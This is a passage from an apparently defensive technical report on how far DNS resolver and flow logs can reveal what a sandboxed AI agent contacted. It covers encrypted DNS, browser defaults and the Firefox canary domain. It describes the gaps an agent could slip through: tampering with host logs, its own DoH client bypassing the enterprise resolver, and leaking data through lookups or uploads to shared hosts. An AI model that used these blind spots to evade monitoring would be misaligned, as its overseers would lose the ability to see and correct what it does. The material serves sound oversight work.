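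A program with its own stub resolver may never call the operating system's lookup functions, and a browser that reuses an address from its internal cache doesn't need to, so a log of those calls can miss their connections. The log is also first written on the machine where the agent works, so an agent with enough privileges could stop or alter it. An operator who wants independent evidence has to send the entries elsewhere as they are written and keep the resolver log as a check.

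### Connections without a lookup

Some software connects to a fixed IP address written into a program, command or file. Allman found more than 23,000 failed attempts to reach one retired time server, apparently because a manufacturer had built its address into home network equipment. Allman also found 11,000 encrypted connections to two addresses that seem to belong to a burglar alarm monitoring service. DNS itself needs fixed addresses to get started, since a machine can't look up the address of its first resolver.

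The 26,385 nameless addresses in Tharayil and colleagues' study were varied. They included 7,252 that were probably home computers exchanging Windows updates, 2,365 that Microsoft appears to use for Teams calls, and 632 time servers. The researchers judged 7.3% of the addresses malicious and left more than a third unexplained. They also checked a random sample of malicious programs. Of the roughly 5,800 that contacted any address, 20.3% made no detectable lookup. Resolver logs have been so useful against malicious software because the other four-fifths did make lookups, but anyone relying on those logs alone would miss about one program in five.

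An unexplained connection is therefore a reason to look further, and weak evidence of bad intent. A list of the fixed addresses that a sandbox's software normally uses would remove many of the innocent cases. (Some firewalls can also refuse connections to addresses that no recent lookup returned.)

Local name files can also leave connections without a matching lookup in the log. Most operating systems still have a small file of names and addresses, descended from HOSTS.TXT, that the stub resolver normally checks before it sends a query. If the file lists the name a program needs, the program connects without querying the resolver. Administrators use the file for test servers and machines on the same network, and container software often adds entries automatically. An operator can account for these connections afterwards by keeping a copy of the file and a record of any changes.

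Programs also reuse connections. A browser or package installer can send hundreds of requests through one open connection, which leaves one entry in the flow log and at most a few in the resolver log. A web client can sometimes use a connection it opened for one host name to send requests for another, if the server has a certificate covering both. A connection can also stay open long after the DNS answer that led to it has expired. *The Role of DNS in Residential Internet Use* (Yu, Koch and colleagues, 2023), an earlier talk on 530 of the Columbia homes, reported that half of the bytes leaving the homes were sent after the DNS record had expired.

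A proxy is a server that makes connections on a client's behalf, and companies often require their machines to use one. The client sends the proxy the name of the host it wants, and the proxy looks it up. The client itself looks up at most the proxy's name. The flow log then lists connections to the proxy, and the matching procedure accounts for all of them without identifying any of the real destinations. The names of those destinations appear in the resolver log under the proxy's address, mixed with those requested by its other clients. VPNs and other tunnels have much the same effect. Operators who run their own proxy can use the proxy's log, which can record the client and the requested host in the same entry.

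The enterprise resolver's log also misses lookups that a program sends to an outside resolver over encrypted DNS. Yu and colleagues thought encrypted DNS could explain only part of their unmatched 17%, since Columbia's default resolvers did not support it. They also suspected applications that use their own lookup systems. One such system, from the Chinese company Tencent, sends name queries to Tencent's servers over HTTP.

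### Lookups without a connection

The opposite mistake is to treat every lookup as a connection. Bermudez and colleagues found that 46 to 50% of DNS answers in their fixed-line recordings, and 30% in their mobile one, led to no TCP connection. Allman found that 37.8% of lookups went unused. The Danish figures come to about 23%. The studies counted differently (Bermudez and colleagues ignored UDP connections, for example), but in each a substantial share of lookups led to no recorded connection.

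Browsers probably cause most of the unused lookups, because they look up links in advance. Allman estimates that if all the unused lookups were made in advance, browsers eventually used about 22% of their speculative lookups. An agent that opens a web page through a browser could therefore add lookups to the log for advertisers and other sites that neither the agent nor its user chose. Command-line tools don't usually look up links in advance, so a lookup from a sandbox without a browser is somewhat better evidence that a program meant to connect.

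One answer may also list several addresses when the program needs only one. Yu and colleagues found that 64% of the addresses in DNS answers were never used in a connection. This doesn't mean that 64% of lookups led to no connection. Similarly, a program that asks for both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address will use only one for a given connection.

Even when a connection attempt follows a lookup, it may fail. *ChamaleoNet* (2025), which presents a device for recording failed network traffic, describes a server that kept trying to reach a repository its owners had shut down. The repository's name still existed in DNS, so each lookup could succeed even though the connection went unanswered. In a resolver log, this would look like regular use. A flow log that records bytes received would show that no data came back.

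A DNS lookup can carry information out of the sandbox even when the log shows no matching flow. Unless a cache answers the query, the resolver normally contacts the domain's authoritative server, whose operator can learn that someone looked up the name. The name itself can also carry data, because whoever controls a domain can accept queries for any name under it.

### Addresses shared by many sites

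Suppose the sandbox looks up packages.example.com and, a minute later, docs.example.org, and the same content delivery network serves both from 192.0.2.10. A connection to that address could then be to either site. The procedure matches it to docs.example.org because that lookup was more recent, but the agent may have been fetching a second package.

Maghsoudlou and colleagues tested their system with two websites that shared an IP address. It assigned all the traffic to the second website, so it was right half the time. With two websites on different addresses, it made no mistakes.

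How often this happens depends on whether one counts addresses or connections. In a five-minute sample of the European provider's DNS data, 88% of addresses had only one name. The proportion of connections with a single candidate can be lower, because busy addresses account for more of the connections. In Allman's data it was a little over 82%. He repeated the analysis with a randomly chosen candidate instead of the latest and found only small changes in the overall results. That is reassuring for a study of averages, but it doesn't help identify the destination of one particular connection.

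Bermudez and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of cases remained ambiguous after they excluded websites that redirect visitors to another of their own names, such as google.com to www.google.com. They suggest returning all the possible names instead of only the latest. An investigator should do the same, then check whether the connection itself revealed a host name, as many TLS connections still do.

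If there was no lookup, an address belonging to a large delivery network identifies little more than the network. Cloudflare, one of the largest, hosted 19% of the domains in the Columbia data. A reverse lookup is a poor substitute. Bermudez and colleagues tried it on 1,000 addresses whose names they already had. It returned the right name for 9%, a name within the right organisation's domain for another 36%, and a completely different name or no answer for the rest.

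### What a host name leaves out

A correct match still gives only a host name. A DNS query doesn't include the path, the part of a web address after the host name. An agent that reads code.example.org/alice/tools and one that uploads a file to code.example.org/mallory/inbox (both invented) make the same lookup. On a code-hosting site or cloud storage service, where thousands of unrelated people keep files under one host name, the path may be the only part of the address that distinguishes routine work from a leak. An ordinary address lookup doesn't include the port either, so it can't show whether the agent made a web request or logged in remotely to the same machine.

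The log also doesn't record the content or size of the exchange. The same A record, with the same 300-second TTL, can precede a request of a few hundred bytes or an upload of 100 gigabytes. The number of lookups doesn't indicate the size either, because it depends on TTLs and caches as much as on activity. Even measurements of the traffic itself can give conflicting results about how heavily people use a service. In the Columbia homes, Apple's iCloud moved half as much data as YouTube, but its connections lasted three times as long in total.

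The flow log adds how much data a connection carried, how long it lasted and which way most of the data travelled. If a sandbox looked up a code-hosting site at 14:20 and then sent 3 GB to the matching address, that is strong evidence of an upload. To find out what the agent uploaded, an investigator would need the harness's log, a proxy that decrypts the traffic, or the hosting company's own records.

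## Encrypted DNS from 2016 and how it bypasses the enterprise resolver

An organisation can read the log of its enterprise resolver, the resolver it runs or has chosen for its machines. A program that sends its queries to a different resolver leaves no entries in that log. Programs could always do this, but plain DNS queries cross the network in readable form, so an administrator could notice them. Three standards published since 2016 encrypt the queries, which makes those sent to other resolvers much harder to notice. The standards' designers wanted to protect people from surveillance and tampering.

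### What anyone on the path could do

When the installer looks up packages.example.com over plain DNS, anyone who controls equipment between the sandbox and the resolver can read the query and the answer. They can also send a false answer, directing the installer to a host of their choice. If the download uses TLS, the installer should detect this, because the false host can't prove that it holds the private key for packages.example.com, but an unencrypted download has no such check.

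Huston (2026) recalls in *Encrypted DNS at OARC 46* that using DNS to observe other people received little attention until Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance. Governments also use DNS for censorship. Siby, Juarez and colleagues (2019) write in *Encrypted DNS ⟹ Privacy?* that censors watch for lookups of banned domains, then break the connection or inject their own answer.

DNSSEC, an older extension, adds digital signatures to DNS records so that a resolver can check that an answer is genuine, but it leaves the query and answer readable. *A Survey on DNS Encryption* (Lyu, Habibi Gharakheili and Sivaraman, 2022) mentions two early encryption schemes, DNSCurve from 2008 and DNSCrypt from 2011. Neither became an official standard or spread widely.

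### DNS over TLS

DNS over TLS (DoT) came first. *Specification for DNS over Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016; RFC 7858) describes how the exchange works.

1. The stub resolver opens a TCP connection to port 853 on the resolver.
2. The two sides perform a TLS handshake, in which they agree on encryption keys.
3. The stub resolver checks the resolver's identity, if its settings require this.
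4. It sends an ordinary DNS message through the encrypted connection, with two extra bytes in front that give the message's length. The answer comes back in the same form.
5. Both sides keep the connection open for later queries.

Keeping the connection open saves time. A plain query over UDP takes one round trip, the time for a message to reach the resolver and a reply to return. In 2016, setting up TCP added another round trip and TLS added two more. A client that reuses the connection makes these extra round trips only once.

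Whether the client must complete the identity check in step 3 depends on how it uses DoT. In opportunistic use, the client encrypts its queries when it can, but may skip the check and may go back to plain DNS if encryption fails. Encryption keeps someone who only listens to the traffic from reading the queries, but an attacker who can interfere with the traffic could impersonate the resolver, or block port 853 and wait for the client to send its queries unencrypted.

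In strict use, the client sends a query only if it can encrypt it and authenticate the resolver. Hu and colleagues authenticate the resolver by giving the client fingerprints of the resolver's public keys in advance. The client computes the fingerprint of the key it receives and must abandon the attempt if it matches none of the stored ones. Clients can also check that the resolver's certificate carries an expected name.

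### DNS over HTTPS

DNS over HTTPS (DoH) puts each DNS query inside a web request. *DNS Queries over HTTPS (DoH)* (RFC 8484; Hoffman and McManus, 2018) describes two main uses: preventing equipment on the path from interfering with DNS, and letting web applications look up names through the browser.

1. The client starts with the web address at which a DoH server accepts queries, for example the path /dns-query on dnsserver.example.net.
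2. It connects to that server, normally on port 443, and checks its certificate as a browser would check a website's.
3. It sends the DNS query as an HTTP request, either in the body of a POST request or encoded in the address of a GET request.
4. The server finds the answer and returns it as the content of an HTTP response.

DNS over HTTPS barely changes the DNS message. In one of Hoffman and McManus's examples, a query for www.example.com is 33 bytes long and has the same format as a plain DNS query. The HTTP response has a success status even if the DNS answer inside it is NXDOMAIN, because the web server handled the HTTP request successfully.

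A DoH client always has to authenticate the server, but the application using it may still use DoH opportunistically, going back to plain DNS if a DoH lookup fails, as Firefox could in 2019. Lyu and colleagues describe browsers with three settings: off, opportunistic and strict. In a user survey they cite, 67% chose opportunistic, 20% strict and 13% off. An opportunistic client can therefore leave entries in the enterprise resolver's log on days when its preferred DoH server is unreachable, and none on other days.

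DoH also lets web caches between the client and the DoH server store and reuse responses to GET requests, so even the DoH server's own log can miss some lookups.

### DNS over QUIC

QUIC is a newer transport protocol that runs over UDP, has built-in encryption and is usually faster to set up than TCP with TLS. *DNS over Dedicated QUIC Connections* (Huitema, Dickinson and Mankin, RFC 9250, 2022) describes how to carry DNS messages directly over QUIC. The client connects to UDP port 853 and sends each query on a separate stream within the connection. A lost packet delays only the lookup it belonged to, whereas in DoT it can delay every message behind it.

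Huitema and colleagues advise clients to use strict settings for DNS over QUIC (DoQ) when they query a recursive resolver. A client with looser settings may try DoT if DoQ fails, and then plain DNS. The standard isn't designed to disguise DoQ as other traffic, so firewalls may be able to recognise it. A client and a server can agree to use port 443 instead, which networks are less likely to block.

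DoQ is still uncommon. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) cites a 2022 search that found just over 1,200 DoQ resolvers, and *DoHFuse* (2026), a paper on identifying websites from encrypted DNS, describes native DoQ traffic as scarce. DoH can also run over QUIC, through HTTP/3, on UDP port 443.

### One query under three protocols

Suppose the sandbox at 10.20.0.15 looks up packages.example.com, and an observer can copy all the traffic between the sandbox and its resolver.

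| What the observer can see | Plain DNS | DoT | DoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the sandbox and the resolver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual port | 53 | 853 | 443 |
| That the traffic is DNS | Yes | Yes, from the port | Not from the port |
| The name packages.example.com | Yes | No | No |
| The answer, 192.0.2.10 | Yes | No | No |
| Message sizes and times | Yes | Yes, though padding can disguise the sizes | Yes, though padding and other web traffic can disguise them |

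An observer who can also see the download may not need the DNS query, because the connection exposes the server's address and often its host name. Encrypted DNS therefore hides the most from an observer who sees only the traffic to the resolver.

### Changing the path or changing the resolver

Encrypting DNS does not by itself stop an enterprise from logging queries. If the sandbox uses DoT to reach the enterprise resolver, the resolver decrypts the query and can log it as it could with plain DNS.

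Encryption prevents a passive sensor between the sandbox and the resolver from reading DNS queries. Weimer's dnslogger, which copied DNS packets from the network, would detect a connection to port 853 but not the names being looked up. An organisation that relied on such a sensor would have to start logging queries on the resolver.

A program can also bypass the enterprise resolver by sending plain DNS queries to a public one. The enterprise resolver then has no record of the queries, but a passive sensor at the edge of the network can still read them.

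| Path and resolver | Enterprise resolver's log | Passive sensor on the path | Outside resolver's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DNS to the enterprise resolver | Has the query | Can read the query | Has nothing from the sandbox directly |
| Encrypted DNS to the enterprise resolver | Has the query | Sees only the encrypted traffic | Has nothing from the sandbox directly |
| Plain DNS to an outside resolver | Has nothing | Can read the query | Can have the query |
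| Encrypted DNS to an outside resolver | Has nothing | Sees only the encrypted traffic | Can have the query |

The bottom row is the difficult case for an investigator. A log of the lookup may well exist, but it belongs to a third party, which may not keep it for long or may remove the client addresses. Cloudflare, which runs the public resolver 1.1.1.1, draws its published statistics from anonymised query logs, according to Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*. Such logs are of little use for tracing a lookup to one sandbox.

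An enterprise that offers encrypted DNS on its own resolver may get better logs. A sender can easily forge the source address on a single UDP message, but it has to complete a handshake with the resolver to use DoT, DoH or DoQ, so the client address in the log is more reliable. A DoH request may also include a User-Agent header that identifies the client software. Hoffman and McManus treat this as a privacy problem and advise clients to send as little such data as possible. The header, which plain DNS queries lack, could help an operator tell an installer's lookups from a browser's.

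Encryption normally covers only the path between the client and the recursive resolver. Huston reports a 2026 study in which only 0.93% of registered domains had authoritative servers that supported DoT or DoQ. A related test using RIPE Atlas probes found no resolvers that contacted authoritative servers over DoQ, and only 44 probes whose resolvers used DoT. Sensors between resolvers and authoritative servers, where Lendl prefers to collect data, can therefore still read almost all the DNS traffic that passes them, although some resolvers now send each server only the part of the name it needs.

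### Applications that bring their own stub resolver

Changing a machine's resolver used to mean changing the operating system's settings, which an administrator could check or lock. An application with its own DoH client ignores those settings. García, Hynek and colleagues (2021) point out in *Large Scale Measurement on the Adoption of Encrypted DNS* that browsers and other programs can contact a DoH provider directly instead of asking the operating system. The application's developer then often decides whether to use DoH, and browsers' choice of a default resolver became the best-known case.

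Suppose the installer has a built-in DoH client that uses dnsserver.example.net. It first needs that server's address. Hoffman and McManus list several ways to get it, including having the developer write the address into the configuration or having the client make one lookup through traditional DNS. The installer then connects to the DoH server on port 443, queries it for packages.example.com, receives 192.0.2.10 and starts the download.

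Neither the enterprise resolver's log nor a host log of the operating system's lookup functions has an entry for packages.example.com. The flow log contains two connections on port 443, one to the DoH server and one to 192.0.2.10. An investigator can't match the download to a lookup in these logs, so it looks like a connection to a fixed address.

If the installer used traditional DNS to find the DoH server, the enterprise resolver's log contains a lookup of dnsserver.example.net. That entry suggests that a program was about to use DoH, but it doesn't show what the program then looked up, and thousands of encrypted queries could follow a single entry.

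Lyu and colleagues cite malware that uses encrypted DNS to receive instructions or send stolen data. Security tools that read plain DNS messages can't inspect these exchanges, so malware can now avoid the resolver logs that used to reveal it fairly often.

### Oblivious DoH

With ordinary DoH, the outside resolver receives both the queried name and the client's address. Oblivious DoH, specified in RFC 9230 in 2022, splits this information between two organisations. *ODoQ* (2025) explains this arrangement and proposes a similar scheme over QUIC.

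The client encrypts its query so that only the resolver can read it, and sends it to a proxy. The proxy forwards it to the resolver, which looks up the name, encrypts the answer for the client, and returns it through the proxy. The resolver therefore receives the name with the proxy's address instead of the client's, and the proxy, which has the client's address, cannot read the name.

An investigator would therefore need records from both organisations and have to match them by time or some other detail. The enterprise's network records contain only an HTTPS connection to the proxy. García and colleagues note that the extra stop also slows lookups.

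### Finding DoH in web traffic

DoT has its own port, TCP 853, so an administrator can find most DoT traffic by listing connections to that port. A client and a server can use a different port if both are configured for it. DoH shares port 443 with other encrypted web traffic, and a client can send DNS queries and ordinary web requests through the same connection.

One way to find DoH is to look for connections to the addresses of known DoH servers. García and colleagues combined all the lists they could find into one with 234 servers. They then scanned the IPv4 internet for machines with port 443 open and tested about 40 million of them for DoH. They found 931 working resolvers, of which 899 weren't on the list. The scan would have missed servers that share an address with other websites and respond only to requests for the right host name. The list was compiled in 2021 and is now out of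 date, but a new one would also miss servers, because anyone can set up a DoH server without announcing it.

A connection to an address on the list might also have been for another service. Siby and colleagues observed that some DoH resolvers, including Google's, didn't necessarily have their own address.

Another way is to recognise DoH by its traffic pattern. A DoH connection carries many small messages and may stay open for a long time, whereas loading a web page usually involves larger downloads. García and colleagues describe a machine-learning classifier by Vekshin and others that identified DoH connections with more than 99% accuracy. However, it worked only on DoH from web browsers and couldn't detect a single query, which may be all that an agent's script makes.

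A detector that is 99% accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when DoH is rare. Suppose one web connection in 1,000 is DoH, and the detector correctly classifies 99% of DoH connections and 99% of the others. Out of 100,000 connections, 100 are DoH, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary connections. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

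### Guessing the names

Finding a DoH connection doesn't reveal the domain names looked up inside it, but the pattern of encrypted traffic can reveal some of them. Opening a web page usually triggers a series of lookups, for the site itself and then for its images, advertisements and scripts. Siby and colleagues tested whether an observer could recognise the page from the sizes and order of the encrypted messages.

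The researchers had virtual machines visit 1,500 web pages up to 200 times each, using DoH, and recorded the traffic to and from the resolver. The pages came from the top, middle and bottom of a list of a million popular sites. For each visit, the researchers noted the length and direction of every encrypted record. A classifier then learned which lengths, and which pairs of consecutive lengths, were typical of each page.

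In a test where every visit was to one of the 1,500 pages, the classifier achieved an F1 score of about 0.90. F1 combines precision (how often the classifier was right when it named a page) with recall (how many visits to that page it found), and 1 is perfect. The score fell to about 0.7 in a harder test, where the classifier had to pick out visits to a small set of monitored pages from traffic that included pages absent from its training data.

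Without padding, message lengths revealed the length of the domain name. The record with the first query was 51 bytes longer than the name, so an 88-byte record pointed to a name of 37 characters. A first query for packages.example.com, which has 20 characters, would produce a 71-byte record, but so would one for any other 20-character name, so the classifier also needed the rest of the page's lookups.

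Padding adds meaningless bytes so that messages of different lengths look the same. The recommended policy rounds queries up to a multiple of 128 bytes and responses to a multiple of 468. Siby and colleagues tried several defences on smaller sets of 700 pages.

| Protection | F1 score |
|---|---|
| DoH without padding | 0.87 |
| DoH with messages padded to multiples of 128 bytes | 0.69 |
| DoH with responses padded to multiples of 468 bytes | 0.43 |
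| DoT with messages padded to multiples of 128 bytes | 0.40 |
| DoH with every message the same length (simulated) | 0.07 |
| DoH through the anonymity network Tor | 0.03 |

Padding made the classifier less accurate, but under the recommended policy it still performed far better than chance because the number and order of messages varied from page to page. DoT is easier to spot than DoH, but with the same padding its contents were harder to guess. The researchers found that DoT message sizes varied less but couldn't establish why.

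*On Cross-Layer Interactions of QUIC, Encrypted DNS and HTTP/3* (2023) cites a study in which padded DoT messages still leaked information. *DoHFuse* applies a neural network to DoH over HTTP/3 and also describes tests of AdGuard, a commercial program that can send a Windows computer's queries over DoQ. AdGuard's packets were nearly uniform in size, which would reduce this kind of leak. The 2025 survey of secure DNS reports no known demonstration of an attack that identifies websites from DoQ, but it assumes that simple padding won't prevent one.

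Such guesses are much weaker evidence than a log. A resolver log contains the exact name from the query, while a classifier can only choose the most similar page among those it has learned. Someone investigating an AI agent usually cares most about an unfamiliar host, such as a server an attacker set up last week, and no classifier will have learned its traffic. The web-page studies also rely on the many lookups a browser makes. A command-line installer may make only one or two, and with padding these could look the same as thousands of others.

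The scores also depend on training and testing the classifier under similar conditions. When Siby and colleagues trained it in one location and tested it in another, scores fell to between 0.63 and 0.75. Training on a desktop and testing on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, brought the score almost to zero, as did switching browsers. An observer could partly overcome this by training a classifier for each setup, since the researchers could tell from the traffic which client and resolver were in use. Scores also dropped by more than a tenth after eight weeks, as sites changed.

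Such inference can still help in deciding which sandbox to examine first, but accusing an agent of contacting a particular host on that basis alone would be risky.

### How much DNS traffic is encrypted

Adoption of encrypted DNS is hard to measure without access to a resolver's own data. *DoH vs DoT* (Huston and Damas, 2022) explains that authoritative servers can't be used to measure it because they receive the resolver's query, not the client's. Data from stub resolvers covers only a few users. The best public figures therefore come from the operators of large resolvers, especially Cloudflare.

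The table combines two sets of Cloudflare figures. Those for one week in February 2025 come from Belson and colleagues, and *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) took the later ones from Cloudflare's public data. Most of the remaining queries used plain DNS over TCP.

| Period | Plain DNS over UDP | DoT | DoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 86.6% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| July to September 2025 | 86.0% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
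| July to September 2026 | 84.7% | 6.7% | 6.2% |

DoH has grown quickly and overtook DoT in September 2026, by 6.68% to 6.35%, although that month's figures were provisional. The combined share of encrypted queries has risen much more slowly, from 11.3% to 12.9% over the whole period.

These figures understate DoH because, according to Belson and colleagues, they leave out the DoH queries Cloudflare answers for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and for other large platforms. Huston gives higher shares for the same resolver in May 2026, 15% for DoH and 10% for DoT. The missing queries could explain the difference for DoH but not for DoT, so the two sets of figures probably differ in some other way too. It seems safe to say that at least an eighth of the queries to 1.1.1.1 are encrypted.

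The share elsewhere is probably lower. People who choose a public resolver may care more than most about privacy, and Huston suspects that internet providers' own resolvers receive far fewer encrypted queries. In early 2021, before much of the growth, García and colleagues found that encrypted protocols carried at most about 0.01% of DNS traffic in the three large organisations they studied. APNIC's *DoH, DoT, and plain old DNS* (2022) also warns that the share of queries doesn't measure the share of users, because some machines send far more queries than others.

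None of these figures covers AI agents separately, and an average is a poor guide to one sandbox, where a single program with its own DoH client can keep most lookups out of the log. Huston and Damas expected few people to set up encrypted DNS by hand ("Only nerds twiddle with the knobs") and thought wide use would depend on software that turned it on automatically.

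## Browser defaults from 2018, the canary domain and enterprise policies

By the time Huston and Damas wrote that, browsers were already turning on encrypted DNS automatically. Firefox moved its American users' lookups to a new resolver, while Chrome kept each user's existing resolver and encrypted the connection to it where it could. Most of the argument was about Firefox because its approach, unlike Chrome's, takes lookups out of the enterprise resolver's log.

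### Two ways of turning it on

Mozilla began work on DoH in 2017 and started testing it in Firefox in June 2018. By September 2019, more than 70,000 people had chosen to turn it on in the release version, according to Mozilla's *What’s next in making Encrypted DNS-over-HTTPS the Default*. That is a small number for a major browser, and Mozilla wanted to protect people who would never look for the setting. The Register's *Mozilla Firefox to begin slow rollout of DNS-over-HTTPS by default* (2019) reported that Firefox would gradually turn on DoH by default for American users from the end of that month, with Cloudflare answering the lookups.

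Firefox began rolling out DNS over HTTPS by default on 25 February 2020. Mozilla's *Firefox continues push to bring DNS over HTTPS by default* names Cloudflare as the default resolver and NextDNS as the alternative. Firefox notified users of the change and let them opt out. Mozilla extended the default to Canada in 2021 and to Russia and Ukraine in 2022.

Google announced a more cautious plan in Chromium Blog's *Experimenting with same-provider DNS-over-HTTPS upgrade* (2019). Chrome would check whether the machine's current DNS provider was on a list of providers that offered DoH. If it was, Chrome would send its queries to that provider's DoH service. Otherwise it would change nothing. The first test covered 1% of users, and only those whose provider was on the list. The Register (2020) reported that Chrome 83 made the upgrade automatic in May 2020.

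Suppose a company laptop uses an enterprise resolver at the private address 10.0.0.53. That address should not be on Chrome's list, so Chrome keeps sending plain queries and the resolver keeps logging them. If the company pays for a public filtering service that is on the list, Chrome encrypts its queries to that service, which can still filter and log them. Firefox's default in the United States would send the laptop's queries to Cloudflare in both cases, unless one of Firefox's checks prevented it.

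Defaults matter because most people keep them. Nisenoff, Sharma and Feamster (2022), in *User Awareness and Behaviors Concerning Encrypted DNS Settings in Web Browsers*, surveyed 189 users of five browsers and had them work through realistic copies of the settings pages. More than 70% kept the default. A few tried to enter their own resolver, but none entered one that would have worked. Edge and Brave, which share Chrome's code, had the same default as Chrome, while DoH was off by default in Opera.

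### Protection from the network, or from its owner

Mozilla's case rests on the networks that people can't choose or don't trust. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi can record every name a customer looks up, and a home internet provider can do so for years. Nisenoff and colleagues note that some providers have logged lookups and shared them with third parties. Encrypting queries to such a provider's own resolver would not help, but sending them to a different resolver might, if its operator handles the data better. Mozilla requires each company on Firefox's list to sign a contract limiting what data it keeps, how long it keeps it, and how it uses it. Fortune (2020) reprinted a message in which Firefox's Twitter account described the change as an obscene gesture to network attackers and to third parties with access to users' data.

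The opposing case is that a network's resolver often serves useful purposes. Parents and schools use it to block adult sites, companies use it to block malicious ones, and internet providers in some countries use it to comply with legal orders. Duo's *Google makes DNS over HTTPS default in Chrome* adds that many enterprises inspect outbound traffic for connections to malicious domains, and that DoH hinders this. DoH causes the same problem for an organisation that relies on its resolver's log as evidence.

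Internal names are a separate problem because many companies run "split-horizon" DNS, in which the company's resolver gives answers that public DNS does not. Suppose payroll.example.com exists only on the company's resolver. Firefox queries Cloudflare, gets NXDOMAIN and falls back to the company's resolver, so the page loads, but Cloudflare has received an internal name. If public DNS has a different address for payroll.example.com, Firefox uses that address without falling back, and the employee reaches the wrong server.

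Some critics also disputed the privacy gain. APNIC's *Centralized DoH is bad for privacy in 2019 and beyond* (2019) argues that people were confusing encryption with privacy, and that centralised DoH by default made everyone's privacy worse. The network operator can still learn much from the connections themselves, while Cloudflare gains a new record of lookups. APNIC also objected that control over name resolution had passed from the user to the browser's maker. ISPreview recounts that a British association of internet providers nominated Mozilla as an "internet villain" over DoH in 2019, then withdrew the nomination after a backlash.

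Chromium Blog's *Addressing some misconceptions about our plans for improving the security of DNS* (2019) denies that Google would redirect anyone's queries to its own resolver, and points out that a provider's parental controls should keep working if the provider stays the same. Keeping the same provider also meant that Chrome's users got no protection from the provider itself. Google estimated that internet providers served about 97% of users' DNS needs, so nearly all users' lookups would still go to the company best placed to sell them.

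Both sides were describing real networks, but a browser has trouble telling them apart. Whether a resolver belongs to a café or a company, the browser gets its address from the local network. Mozilla's solution was to let network operators signal to the browser which kind of network they ran.

### How the canary domain works

A canary domain is a domain name that software looks up to check whether the network's operator has asked for encrypted DNS to be left off. Mozilla's is use-application-dns.net. Mozilla's *Canary domain* specifies which answers count as that request.

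1. Firefox starts up, or notices that the machine has changed networks.
2. It asks the resolver in the operating system's settings for the address of use-application-dns.net. It does not ask its DoH provider.
3. On a network with no special configuration, the resolver fetches the public answer. A NOERROR response with at least one A or AAAA record means that the network has no objection.
4. An administrator who does object configures the resolver to answer differently. NXDOMAIN counts as a signal, and so does any other error, such as SERVFAIL (server failure). A NOERROR response with neither an A nor an AAAA record counts too.
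5. If Firefox receives any of those signals, it leaves DoH off for the rest of its session on that network and uses the operating system's resolver.

Grover gives Mozilla's reasons for this design in *Mozilla Canary Domain*, slides for a November 2019 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the RFCs. Firefox could have detected filters by looking up sites that filters usually block. Grover calls that a really bad idea without saying why, but one obvious drawback is that the resolver's log would contain a lookup of an adult site that the user had never tried to visit.

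NXDOMAIN was a convenient signal because filters already block names, so an administrator only had to add one more to a list. If a successful lookup had meant "leave DoH off" instead, administrators would have needed to create an answer, which filtering products were less likely to support than blocking a name. Firefox would also have switched DoH off by accident on some networks, because they replace NXDOMAIN with an address of their own, typically to show advertisements to people who mistype a name.

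Mozilla introduced the canary domain before a standard existed because it wanted a method that would work without anyone else writing and installing new software. It described the canary as a temporary measure until a standards body adopted a way for networks to announce DNS filtering.

If the enterprise resolver logs a query for use-application-dns.net from 10.20.0.15, that machine is probably running Firefox. If the recorded answer contains an address, the network did not signal Firefox to leave DoH off, and the log may lack the browser's later lookups. Operators can use such entries in old logs as a hint about which machines' lookups are missing.

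### Why a user's own choice wins

The canary domain affects DoH only when Firefox has turned it on by default. Mozilla's *Configure networks to disable DNS over HTTPS* explains that Firefox ignores the network's signal if the user has turned DoH on manually. Once a user changes the DoH settings at all, Firefox permanently stops running its automatic checks. This makes sense for Mozilla's purpose, since a user may have turned DoH on because of the network that is sending the signal.

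An enterprise can use the canary domain to make a request but not to enforce it. Cisco's filtering service Umbrella sends the signal for its customers by default, but Cisco's *Maintain DoH in Firefox and Chrome* tells them to also impose settings on their own machines if they want to be sure.

A network that supports encrypted DNS may still block the canary domain. The University of Cambridge began blocking use-application-dns.net in September 2019, although Mozilla had no plans to turn DoH on for British users. Finch (2020), in *Firefox and DNS-over-HTTPS*, calls the block precautionary and not strictly necessary. The university's central resolvers had supported encrypted DNS for well over a year, so Firefox users there could change their settings to encrypt their queries and still use the university's resolvers. The block also applied, without any action by the department, wherever a department's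 forwarder passed queries to the central resolvers, because its users received the university's answer.

### The untrusted network can send the signal too

On 1 October 2019 the DNS engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer objected on a mailing list for network operators that the canary contradicted DoH's goals by "allowing the very party you don't trust to remotely disable security". Martin (2019), in *This DNS over HTTP thing*, quotes the objection and agrees that the canary looked like a glaring hole. An internet provider that sells its customers' lookups could keep collecting them by blocking the canary domain.

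An attacker on the same Wi-Fi who can forge DNS answers could also use the canary domain to turn off Firefox's default DNS over HTTPS, because Firefox sends the canary query to whatever resolver the operating system uses, often over plain DNS. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla and Chrome about to enable DNS over HTTPS* describes a similar weakness in another check Firefox planned, which compared a local resolver's answers with a remote one's. An attacker could deliberately make the answers differ.

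Mozilla replied that it would watch for abuse. Grover's slides define abuse as blocking the canary "above the end-customer level", so a parent or a company may send the signal, but an internet provider shouldn't send it for all its customers. Firefox would report how often the signal appeared. Slashdot's *Firefox Will Soon Encrypt DNS Requests By Default* quotes press coverage in which Mozilla said it would "revisit" the approach if it found attackers using it. Users who don't trust their network can also turn DoH on manually.

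This is a partial answer. Monitoring can catch a large provider that blocks the canary domain for millions of customers, because anyone can query it. Monitoring is much less likely to catch an attacker in one café for an afternoon, and the manual override protects only people who know they need it. With the canary in place, DoH by default still defends against someone who only eavesdrops, or a provider that chooses not to send the signal, but it offers little protection against someone willing to tamper with DNS.

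### Measuring how many networks sent it

Wes Hardaker, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (USC ISI), set out to count the networks that were blocking the name. In a measurement he created on 21 September 2019, 1,000 RIPE Atlas probes queried use-application-dns.net once a day. USC ISI's *Measuring the size of Mozilla's DOH Canary Domain* defines the share for each day as

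100 × NXDOMAIN answers / (real answers + NXDOMAIN answers).

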